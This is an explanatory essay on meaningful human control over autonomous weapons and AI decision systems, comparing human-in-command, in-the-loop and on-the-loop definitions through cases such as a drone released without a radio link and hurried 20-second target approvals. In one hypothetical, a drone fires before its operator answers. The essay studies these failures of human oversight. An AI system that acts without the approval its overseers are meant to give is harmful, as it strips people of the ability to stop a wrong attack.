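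Command can become a formality too. The EESC warned in 2017 that workers who use AI may lose key skills. If the hospital relies on the software for five years and does not replace radiologists who leave, the managers will still have the right to switch it off, but they will have nobody to read the scans without it.

### A commander who releases a weapon for two hours

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone over ten square kilometres of open country at 06:00. It may attack only armoured vehicles, has no radio link, and flies home at 08:00. The commander has decided whether, when, where and against what to use it, so he is in command by the expert group's definition, but he is out of the loop for the whole two hours.

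At 07:00 the commander's headquarters learns that a friendly column has taken a wrong turn into the area. He could radio a platoon, but he cannot reach the drone. He still has authority over it and is accountable for what it does, so he has command without control. Hepworth and colleagues cite four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring the situation and progress. The commander carried out the first three before launch. He can still follow events on the ground, but he cannot change the drone's orders in response. Those who argue that human-in-command should not count as meaningful control have this kind of case in mind.

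The chance of such a surprise grows with the length of the release. If it is 5 per cent in any hour, it is about 10 per cent over two hours and 46 per cent over twelve. Instead of releasing the drone for twelve hours, the commander could release it for one hour at a time, twelve times. The drone would spend as long over the area, but he would make twelve decisions, each with newer information. If the friendly column turned up during the third hour, it would be in danger for less than an hour before he could decide not to release the drone again.

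The definition of human-in-command sets no maximum time between the decision to use a weapon and its attack. Somebody who lays a mine has decided when and where to use it, but the mine may still be there after the war has ended and farmers have returned to the field. The expert group's reference to a particular situation offers a more useful limit than any number of hours. If the release outlasts the situation that the commander assessed, he has not really decided to use the weapon in the situation where it attacks. At the other extreme, he might release the drone against a single vehicle he has already identified. His decision to use the weapon is then also his approval of the attack, so he is both in command and in the loop.

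Several people may share the role of human in command. For example, a ministry might buy a drone and review its record, a general might write the rules on when operators must approve an attack, and a captain might pick where and when it operates. Each meets part of the expert group's definition, and after a mistaken strike each can blame the other two. Annett and Giordano name this diffusion of responsibility as the operational risk at their fourth level of autonomy. Australian doctrine holds the commander accountable, but the expert group listed what a human in command should be able to do without specifying who that person should be.

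## What meaningful human control requires

After a mistaken strike, the ministry, the general and the captain could each claim to have controlled part of what the drone did. Judging these claims requires knowing how much control is enough. Most definitions of meaningful human control require information, understanding and responsibility, but they differ on whether someone must be able to intervene while the system is running.

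### What Article 36 asked for

Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The phrase came out of a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a government spokesman promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had imagined a drone that searches for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting that drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed what the laws of war require.

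The group replied in April with *Killer Robots* (2013). The law tells attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and no formula gives the tipping point. Article 36 therefore thought that people had to make this judgement, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It set three minimum requirements:

- information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects;
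- action: a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack;
- accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". Somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, but Article 36 considered that alone "clearly not sufficient". It accepted that one attack may include several objects, but not that one decision could cover several attacks that each need timely consideration. If the drone destroys six armoured vehicles parked side by side, that might count as one attack. But if it finds them one by one over two hours, in different parts of the valley, there are probably six attacks, and the commander has taken only one positive step.

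Article 36 (2016) later reduced the case for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, is not really in control. The group now listed four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information; timely human judgement, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability.

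The 2016 paper also explains why limits on area and time matter. If two environments are equally complex, a weapon that travels further or operates for longer is under less control, because people enter the area and the commander's aims may change. A large area at sea may still be easier to understand than a small one on land. Article 36 feared that armies would respond to autonomous weapons by defining "attack" more broadly. If a week of drone flights over a province counts as one attack, a single legal judgement at the start covers all of it, and an operation that looks acceptable overall may include many unlawful strikes.

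Others soon dropped the reference to individual attacks. Human Rights Watch (2016) used "meaningful human control" for control over selecting and engaging targets. UNIDIR warned that some people meant control over a weapon system, others control over its critical functions, and others control over each attack. For example, an army that maintains its drones well and can recall them at any time controls the weapon system, even if nobody has looked at any of the targets.

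### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They are concerned with the responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022) defines in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a powerful drug may fail the first test because no reason would change what they do. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but fail the second test because those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people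 act, and turn the two tests into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Behaving well on one occasion is not enough. If children are near the target, the system should detect them and hold back. If no children are there, it should still be true that the system would have held back had they been present.

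Their example of failure is an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies. It labels every new picture correctly, but then someone notices that it relies on the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it would label a husky in snow as a wolf. The drone's software could fail the same way. If the armoured vehicles in its training pictures mostly stood in churned-up mud, it might pass every test in muddy fields and then attack a tractor in mud.

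The relevant reasons can come from people other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities have set, even if the person inside wants to interpret them more loosely. Designers can also satisfy the condition by simplifying the surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still track human reasons if it has a lane that cyclists can't enter.

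**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible. The same person must understand both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders know that they are responsible, but they lack training and overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case even if everyone involved is conscientious.

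This understanding can come well before the harmful event. A drunk driver may be unable to choose responsibly at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Responsibility for harm caused by a weapon could similarly trace back to a commander who launched it or to an engineer who approved its software.

Neither condition requires anyone to be able to intervene. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, had wanted an operator to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, whereas Mark Roorda had argued that commanders could keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance in time and space, but they do not agree that existing procedures will always be enough. A general would have to know, among other things,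 how accurate the weapon was, whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether anyone could switch it off.

In 2018, they also thought that a weapon able to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would fail the tracking condition. Better technology could change that judgment, but better software would not satisfy Asaro.

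A drone that reliably recognised friendly vehicles would not attack the friendly column that strayed into its area, and so would track the commander's reasons even though he couldn't reach it. A supervised drone without that ability might attack the column while its supervisor was looking at another screen. It is difficult to prove that a system tracks reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want its responsiveness to those reasons to be demonstrable and verifiable, which means testing it in situations that have not happened yet, and they leave open how much reliability is enough.

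An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war for military advantage, the weapon tracks her bad reasons and the result traces back to her, so she has meaningful control and is guilty of an unlawful attack.

### NATO's six dimensions

A NATO research group tried to make human control more measurable. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* gives the group's working description of human control: people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, either to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. An earlier NATO team had divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree.

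The table applies them to two people from earlier sections. One is an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds, as the disputed press reports from Gaza describe. The other is the commander who releases a drone for two hours without a radio link.

| Dimension | Officer with 20 seconds per name | Commander who releases the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can approve or refuse, perhaps under pressure to approve | Can choose the area, hours and type of target, or not launch |
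| Ability to influence the system | Can stop each attack | Can set limits before launch, but change nothing afterwards |
| Time to decide | 20 seconds | As long as the planning takes; none after launch |
| Understanding of the situation | Has checked little except that the target is male | Good at 06:00, out of date by 07:00 |
| Understanding of the system | Does not know why it listed the name | Depends on training |
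| Ability to predict | Cannot tell which names are mistakes | Good for enemy tanks, poor for a friendly column that takes a wrong turn |

The commander does better than the officer in most rows, even though the officer is in the loop and the commander is not. This is possible because the NATO team expressly allowed influence "in real time, or in advance", the latter by setting bounds on what the system may do. Boardman and McNeish say that control in advance may be the only feasible kind when people cannot supervise a system in real time. Thinking through possible moral and legal problems beforehand then becomes much more important.

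The six dimensions have no pass mark and no weights. The commander's careful planning might compensate for his inability to call the drone back if a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another, but it might not if each dimension has its own minimum. Boardman and McNeish do not say which rule applies, so two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about who had meaningful control.

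The group's final report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (December 2025), sorts control by when people exercise it, whether one person or several do so, and whether it is direct or indirect. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group identified 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and training for organisations, and said that no single solution would suit every case. The group's "bowtie" model links human-machine systems to organisations, societies, and Earth and space, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Control probably depends on most or all of these levels, but a wider model makes it harder to say that a particular attack was not under control.

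### Nominal control

Boardman and McNeish use "nominal human control" for a role that exists mainly to satisfy a policy. The person has too little time, understanding or power to affect what the system does. Such a person may also serve as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they could not really control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

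People can lack meaningful control for different reasons. The officer with 20 seconds has the power to refuse but lacks time and information. A supervisor whose stop command arrives after the missile has hit may understand the situation fully and lack only the power to stop the strike. In the F-18 shootdown, the tactical director had a veto but did not realise he needed it. The Army board that blamed him treated his control as real, but if he had no fair chance to know what mode the batteries were in, his control was closer to nominal.

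A person in command can be just as powerless. A general who signs a release form for a weapon he has never seen in operation only formally decides whether to use it. Nominal control is therefore a reason to examine each case rather than a fifth category alongside in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop and in command.

### Is the concept too vague?

States and scholars have complained that meaningful human control is too ambiguous to serve as law or policy and that it lacks a unifying theory. Engineers have a similar complaint, since they cannot test a drone for a quality as vague as "meaningful". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) reports that critics consider the concept ill-defined, insensitive to the context of an operation and of little help in design.

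Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" control would be equally vague until somebody said what they required, and that "meaningful" was there to mark a threshold that states still had to negotiate. In a later paper, it called the phrase a "placeholder". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) defend this as "constructive ambiguity", because it lets governments talk without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. They add that much work remains on the content.

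A stronger argument for the concept, made by UNIDIR, is that the laws of war already prohibit weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering" or have "indiscriminate effects", though the treaties define neither term. A prohibition can evidently work without a precise definition, but it needs some agreement on the central cases, and UNIDIR's own paper suggests that this was missing. Some people took control to mean that an operator monitored the system and made every critical decision, while others thought a reliable and predictable design was enough.

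A strict definition could also rule out existing weapons. UNIDIR cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons already in service would fail one set of minimum standards that participants proposed at a UN meeting in 2014. Governments are unlikely to accept a definition that outlaws much of what they own, so the term's vagueness may have been useful to them.

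### Checklists and design patterns

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked for common ground among earlier proposals for what meaningful human control requires and arrived at five facets: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Weaponeering is the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target.

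The facets depend on each other. Suppose the commander knows what the drone can recognise and who lives in the valley. With this awareness, he can choose a small warhead (weaponeering) and keep the flight away from the one inhabited farm (context control). Both choices help him predict what will happen, and because he could predict it, others can fairly hold him accountable. In this scheme, awareness fails if he doesn't understand the system, trusts it too much or knows too little about the surroundings, and every later step is then based on a mistake.

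Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group that includes van den Hoven, translated tracking and tracing into four properties for designers:

- people have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within them;
- the people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations, meaning roughly that they do not work from conflicting pictures of the situation;
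- a person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system;
- explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The idea of a defined domain comes from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads and conditions in which automated driving may work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add values and social norms to that specification. For the drone, the domain might include open country but exclude places where civilians gather.

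One of their two scenarios involves a hiring system. Applicants record answers on video, and software scores their faces, voices and word choice. Its developers trained it on videos of the employer's current staff and their performance reviews. The employer sets the passing score, and the software lists the applicants who advance. The employer hopes to make the workforce more diverse, but software that learned from the current staff could well favour people who resemble them. Nobody explains the scores to the employer or the applicants.

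The employer is in command because it chose the system and the threshold, and most people would hold it responsible for the result. But it can't see why any candidate failed, so its responsibility exceeds its ability to control the system. To close that gap, it would need an explanation of the scores or somebody with the time and authority to review them. A checklist can be useful without an exact definition of "meaningful", because it identifies something to fix.

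Military design patterns are the closest to practice. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) classifies them by what is being controlled, when and by whom. Each question has three possible answers, which gives 27 possible patterns, and the paper describes five of them.

| Pattern | What the people need | Example |
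|---|---|---|
| One person in real time | Situation awareness | The operator of a small reconnaissance drone |
| A team in real time | Situation awareness shared across the team | The crew and analysts of a Reaper drone |
| Instructions in advance | The ability to foresee what the system will meet | Harpy, which may search for a radar for two hours |
| A goal in advance | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the system turns goals into actions | A fictional microdrone with a picture of its victim's face |
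| Human-machine team | Justified trust that develops over time | Soldiers and robots that search a house together |

Van Diggelen and colleagues think that Harpy can be under meaningful control because its user specifies the radar signature in advance, has to predict only two hours ahead, and does not use it in places as unpredictable as a city. They think the microdrone from the campaign film *Slaughterbots* is not under meaningful control, because its user could hardly know what it would do if the victim stood in a crowd or somebody else looked like him. They also think the fifth pattern is not yet feasible, because machines still work poorly in teams.

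Under their account of advance control, two people could plan with equal care and only the lucky one would have control. They describe a person who sends a drone to photograph a village and plans a route around its sacred buildings. If the village is as the person imagined, the flight was under meaningful control. If the drone meets an unforeseen funeral procession, the person's foresight was faulty and control may have been lost. It would be more useful to judge the planning by what a careful person could have foreseen, because a commander needs to know before launch whether the weapon will be under control.

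Van Diggelen and colleagues also disagree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven about who can supply the judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a designer's reasons and understanding can be enough. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that the microdrone's user cannot rely on the manufacturer, even one who built it responsibly, because the manufacturer is too far from the attack to know its circumstances.

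There are also civil versions, such as a framework by Calvert and colleagues (2020) for analysing automated driving. None of this work removes all the vagueness, because each list contains a word such as "appropriate" or "sufficient" that somebody still has to turn into a number or a rule. But the work does break one large disagreement into smaller ones, about how far ahead a commander can see or how well an operator understands the software, and researchers can study some of those.

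### Must somebody be able to intervene?

The main definitions still differ in what they require of a person around the time of the attack, and measurement cannot resolve this disagreement. The table sorts the definitions by that requirement. "In command only" means a person has set the limits in advance and nobody is in or on the loop. "Can pass" means the arrangement qualifies if the person also has the necessary information and understanding.

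| Definition | Needed around the time of the attack | In the loop | On the loop | In command only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asaro | A decision to start each attack | Can pass | Fails if the software starts the attack | Fails |
| Article 36 in 2013 | A positive step to start each attack | Can pass | Fails on a literal reading | Fails, unless the launch starts only one attack |
| Article 36 in 2016 | A judgement on each attack, and a timely way to act on it | Can pass | Can pass if the supervisor judges each attack | Fails, except for a brief attack on an objective that a person has assessed |
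| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Nothing, if tracking and tracing hold | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| NATO group | Nothing, if influence in advance is enough | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
| Van Diggelen and colleagues | Nothing, if people can foresee the situation | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |

No definition counts every in-the-loop system as meaningful human control, since an uninformed approval fails them all. The last column depends almost entirely on the choice of definition. If a human must decide on each attack, the commander's two-hour release is ruled out, however accurate the drone or empty the valley. Under the other definitions, the answer depends on the drone's accuracy and how empty the valley is, so it may differ from one flight to the next.

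The strictest definitions also exclude human-on-the-loop, because a supervisor doesn't start the attack. To accept human-on-the-loop but reject human-in-command, a definition must require that a person have a chance to stop each attack, but not that a person start it. Article 36 comes closest to this in its 2016 paper. It interprets the laws of war as calling for a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack, but for weapons that operate longer, it says only that some capacity for timely intervention "may be necessary".

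## The argument that only in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs qualify

If meaningful human control requires a chance to stop each attack, only human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs can provide it. Some people hold roughly this view, but it is hard to find anyone who has set out the whole argument.

### Who makes the argument

Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology summarises the argument to rebut it. He says some people think a weapon is under meaningful human control only if humans take part in its decisions or at least oversee them, possibly with the power to intervene. Taking part corresponds roughly to being in the loop, and overseeing to being on the loop. By writing "possibly", Wood leaves open whether an overseer who cannot intervene would be enough. He doesn't mention human-in-command in this summary, but a person who only launches a weapon presumably neither takes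 part in its later decisions nor oversees them.

The closest thing to an endorsement of this argument comes from Airbus engineers who worked on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European programme for a new fighter aircraft and accompanying drones. In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, Azzano, Boria and colleagues define in, on and out of the loop by how much a human does in the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) cycle. They call for meaningful human control, "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop", at the most important points of the design. Their recommendation is for one weapon programme, and they do not explain why no other arrangement would qualify.

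They also do not discuss human-in-command, although they worked with the European expert group's assessment list. They tried out only its questions on transparency and accountability, and left for future work human agency and oversight, the heading under which the group's guidelines deal with human-in-command. They consider human control over a system's "operational parameters, conditions and constraints through space and time" a key factor. A commander exercises much the same control when he chooses where and when a drone operates, so the omission of human-in-command does not imply that they reject it.

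The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists the same three types of autonomy, and Bruno Carron of Airbus co-wrote both it and the FCAS paper. Anyone who starts from these three types and rejects out-of-the-loop weapons is left with only in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs. Part of the argument's appeal may come from such lists, which omit human-in-command.

Küsters and Conradie discuss the loop and meaningful human control side by side, but they do not say that only in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs qualify. They place the arrangements on a spectrum, with human-in-the-loop at the end that in theory gives the most control, and insist that the human's role must be "substantive, informed, and capable of influencing outcomes". They think high-risk uses may need real-time oversight and intervention, while lower-risk systems may rely more on careful design,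 testing and regulation.

They most want treaties to address what they call "human beyond the loop", in which nobody can reconstruct afterwards why a system attacked what it did. A drone with no radio link but a complete, readable log would be out of the loop but not beyond it. Even if an officer approved every attack, a system could still be beyond the loop if it kept no record of why it had recommended them.

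### The premises

The full argument is therefore a reconstruction from views that different people hold. It has four premises:

1. A person has meaningful control over an action only if they can knowingly change that particular action before it takes effect.
2. Approving each action, or supervising with a veto, can give a person this power.
3. Deciding only whether, when and how to use a system cannot.
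4. Full autonomy leaves nobody with this power.

If all four are true, only human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are compatible with meaningful human control.

The opening premise excludes several people who might seem to have control. A sleeping supervisor cannot knowingly change an attack. Someone who watches the drone's video but has no stop button cannot change the attack. An analyst who corrects the software after a bad strike changes later attacks, but not that one.

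The premise must mean that somebody has the power to change the attack at some point after the particular target is known. It can't require this power to last until impact, because that would exclude a homing missile fired at a target that a person approved.

Hepworth and colleagues similarly define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention over a system's actions", but they don't recommend it as a standard. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit them to meet such a requirement, which is part of their case for talking about command instead.

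Campaigners have been more willing to require that humans be able to intervene. DiNapoli compares four definitions that organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017, and three include this requirement. The definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control fits the argument best. It requires a commander to be able to "perceive and react to any change" that has arisen since the attack was planned, and to have a means of stopping the attack quickly. The commander who learned at 07:00 that a friendly column had strayed into his drone's area did not meet this requirement, because he could not react to the change.

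The exception among the four is a 2015 definition from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. It requires informed decisions about the use of weapons, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. DiNapoli also rejects requiring a power to intervene, on the grounds that this is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do. According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, meaningful human control was about the processes and rules that humans create and govern, and never required somebody to press a button for every shot.

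The premises are enough to exclude human-in-command and full autonomy. To show that approval and supervision can qualify, we must also assume that the person could meet the other requirements of meaningful control, including understanding the system and being accountable for the result. Few people would deny this.

### Compatible with control, but not sufficient for it

An arrangement is compatible with meaningful human control if a person in it could have such control in at least one realistic case, and sufficient for it if the person has such control in every case. *Regulating autonomous weapons*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, claims only that human-on-the-loop weapons are compatible with meaningful human control, since they give "the option—but not the guarantee" of it.

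The evidence on hurried approvals and late vetoes counts against the claim that approval or a veto guarantees meaningful control, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. If officers in Gaza really approved names after 20 seconds, they were in the loop with very little control. The director in the F-18 shootdown had a veto but didn't know he needed to use it, and most of the people who tested Anthropic's coding agent approved a clearly dangerous command.

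Compatibility would be much harder to refute, because someone would have to show that no person in the role could ever knowingly change an action. The experiments show otherwise, since some of the testers refused the dangerous command and reviewers of company reports caught about four in five of the wrong digits. Still, compatibility is a weak recommendation, because it means only that meaningful control is possible. An army that buys a human-on-the-loop system may get no such control if it trains the supervisors badly.

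Accuracy is separate from control. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI performed significantly worse overall than the better of the human or the AI alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Where the AI was better than the human, combining them made the results worse. These findings are a good reason to ask whether an approval step will reduce mistakes, but they do not show that the reviewers lacked control. A reviewer who rejects a correct recommendation after careful thought has knowingly changed an action, even though the outcome is worse.

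Compatibility also depends on the task. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has very little time before the gun fires. According to DiNapoli, a former operator said that this kind of involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". An operator with too little time to check a shell cannot meaningfully control that shot, but might have enough time to check a slow drone. So the premise that approval and veto can give a person the required power is true in general, but false for some tasks.

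Human Rights Watch, as DiNapoli reads its 2012 report, argued that a system with very limited supervision is really out of the loop. This would rescue the premise, because a supervisor without the power to change an action would no longer count as on the loop. But it would make the label much harder to apply. At present, an engineer can call a weapon human-on-the-loop because it has a stop button. Under the stricter definition, somebody would first have to measure how quickly real supervisors notice, understand and stop a wrong attack, and the answer might change with a new crew.

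### What a decision on use can change

The premise that a decision on use is not enough is false under at least one definition of human-in-command. In the white paper by Kopeinik and colleagues, a person in command takes part in every decision, and so has at least as many chances to change an action as someone who only approves it.

Under the European Economic and Social Committee's formula, people decide "if, when and how" to use AI, which does not let anybody stop a particular action. But the formula also requires control at all times, which probably means somebody must be on the loop as well.

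The European expert group's definition is the most important test because it includes ensuring that somebody can override a decision the system has made. Suppose the drone decides to attack at 07:10 and fires 20 seconds later. If a person is watching and can cancel the attack within those 20 seconds, the override is a veto, and this human in command passes the same test as a supervisor. An override that comes only after the missile has hit cannot change the attack. If nobody is watching, somebody may have the power to override but won't know when to use it.

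In civil uses there may be more time between a decision and its effect, so an override that could be useless on a battlefield might work as a veto. For example, a bank's software might reject a loan application at 09:00 and send the letter at 17:00, which would give a manager eight hours to override the rejection. Even the next morning, the manager might be able to reverse it before the applicant has lost anything.

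The premise is true where nobody can override the system, which the expert group's definition seems to allow. The commander whose drone has no radio link cannot alter a particular attack. Neither can Küsters and Conradie's human over the loop, who only sets a task or gives feedback afterwards.

*Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, uses "over the loop" a little differently, to describe an operator who has strategic oversight but no detailed control. This operator may be less able to intervene than somebody on the loop, or may have less information on which to base an intervention. For example, the operator might be able to recall a whole group of drones but not to stop one of them from firing. In that case, the operator can change a particular attack only if there is time to recall the group and the operator knows enough to want to.

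Even a person who is only in command approves the attack if he releases a drone against a single vehicle he has already identified. The premise should therefore cover only people who decide before the particular target is known and cannot reach the system afterwards.

Put that way, the argument has some support. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a Dutch approach to human control and find it "deeply problematic" insofar as it leaves a weapon's autonomy unrestrained after deployment, especially among civilians. But they think milder forms of control might be enough for some defensive weapons and for weapons that operate in very limited surroundings. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which DiNapoli quotes, is more tentative, doubting whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none while a weapon selects and attacks targets.

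*Future Combat Air System*, a text by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation that runs a forum on FCAS with Airbus, takes a position in between. It says that people must not only decide to use an automated system but also configure it to guarantee meaningful human control. This suggests that the right settings could supply what the decision to launch lacks. Firlej and Taeihagh call such settings "control-by-design" and distinguish them from direct control, by which a person ends an attack that is under way. Anyone who accepts control by design will reject the argument's assumption that only direct control over a particular action counts.

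The remaining premise, about full autonomy, is almost true by definition for Azzano and colleagues, who define a system as out of the loop when no human can intervene. It is also true of an unattended drone with a working radio link. Somebody could stop that drone, but they wouldn't know what it was doing because nobody is watching it.

A drone that a commander launches without a communications link is both human-in-command and fully autonomous after launch. The claims that each arrangement prevents meaningful control are therefore either both true or both false for that flight. If careful planning could give the commander meaningful control over the drone's attacks, both would be false. The argument would exclude a weapon for its full autonomy alone only if nobody had decided to use it.

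France and Germany seem to have had something like that in mind in June 2021 when, according to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol*, they proposed that states renounce weapons that operate "completely outside a human chain of command and control". This wording probably doesn't cover the drone that the commander releases for two hours, because he belongs to such a chain. The argument that only in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs qualify would still exclude it.

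### Does each design have one correct label?

The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that people can agree which label a design should have. DiNapoli thinks they cannot, and gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and slows it when something is in the way. The same driver in the same car is in the loop if the process in question includes steering and deciding when to switch the cruise control on or off, but on the loop if the process is only the management of speed and distance, which the driver monitors.

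His military example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed "loyal wingman" that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a fighter. In 2022 the Air Force secretary compared the fighter pilot to somebody who calls plays for a team. DiNapoli doubts that this puts the pilot in the loop, since an American football coach who calls a play is not in it. The pilot might instead be on the loop, though Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only an initial order to be out of the loop. At the other extreme, James Baker, an author whom DiNapoli also cites, says that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. If Baker is right, no weapon is out of the loop and the argument excludes very little.

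DiNapoli also cites Joseph Chapa, a Pentagon official, who applied General Norman Schwarzkopf's "mother of all briefings" from the 1991 Gulf War to an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones. Chapa concluded that one could call the swarm human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-out-of-the-loop. For example, a general who orders the swarm to attack is in the loop of the whole operation. A staff officer who follows the swarm on a screen and can recall it is on the loop of the mission. When one drone picks a tank to attack, every human may be out of the loop.

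The problem does not depend on new technology. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to attack but out of the loop when the missile sets its course.

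People also disagree about how to label weapons that have been in service for decades. The Strategist describes C-RAM as on the loop, because it fires by itself unless somebody aborts. DiNapoli's former operator describes pressing a button to authorise firing, which sounds like an in-the-loop design. DiNapoli also writes that a human can be directly involved, supervising or outside the process, so each description may be correct for some way of using the gun. The Strategist says that Patriot requires a human to press "Confirm" before it engages, but that is true only of its semi-automatic mode. A label for Patriot is incomplete without the mode, and the F-18 case shows what can happen when the person in charge loses track of it.

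Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, attributes much of the confusion to mixing up tactical and operational loops. At the operational level, a human always authorises the use of force and sends troops or weapons into the field, but at the tactical level a particular shot may involve no human. An official who promises "a human in the loop" may mean that a human authorises the operation, while the audience understands that a human is involved in each shot. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, would drop the loop language and speak of human judgement and responsibility instead.

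### Other objections to the loop

The difficulty of drawing the loop is one of DiNapoli's four objections. Another is that the labels set no minimum quality for human involvement, so it makes no difference whether the person is "awake or asleep at the switch". He draws on Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who list nine roles for a human in the loop. Some, such as correcting errors, could improve a decision, but others, the "warm body" roles, exist to preserve people's jobs. This is a serious problem for an army that treats the presence of a human as proof of control. It does not refute the argument about compatibility, which includes no claim that every human in the loop has meaningful control.

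DiNapoli also complains that the loop directs attention to the operator and away from the designers. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, who had lost track of which station was steering the ship. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely. In the mode they were using, another station could take over the steering without the helm's agreement. The crew were in the loop, but designers had shaped how much control they had.

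The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes the same complaint using a hypothetical drone strike. The drone predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and asks an operator for permission to attack. While the operator is still deliberating, the drone fires without having received approval or refusal, and six noncombatants die. The article argues that it is wrong to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control. Someone had already decided that the drone would fire if it received no answer. That is a good reason to hold designers and planners responsible, but it does not show that any of them could have changed this strike once the vehicle had been found.

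DiNapoli's last objection is that thinking in terms of a loop is backwards, because it means starting with what a machine does and then finding a place for the human. Providence agrees, and recommends deciding first what the human's task is and then where a machine could help. This is sensible advice for designing a weapon, but it doesn't affect whether a commander can stop a particular attack.

Wilson and colleagues object instead that most AI decision systems contain no loop at all. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. A program that scores loan applications takes in data from many places and produces a decision, but usually sends nothing back to those places. In everyday speech, a person kept "in the loop" receives information and normally has nothing to do. A company can say that a human is in the loop when that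 person only receives reports, and let customers assume the person has control.

Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Their distinction between information and control is also useful for weapons. The headquarters that heard about the friendly column was in the information loop but not the control loop. More screens would not have helped the commander, because he already knew enough to want to stop the drone.

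### Labels for one action at a time

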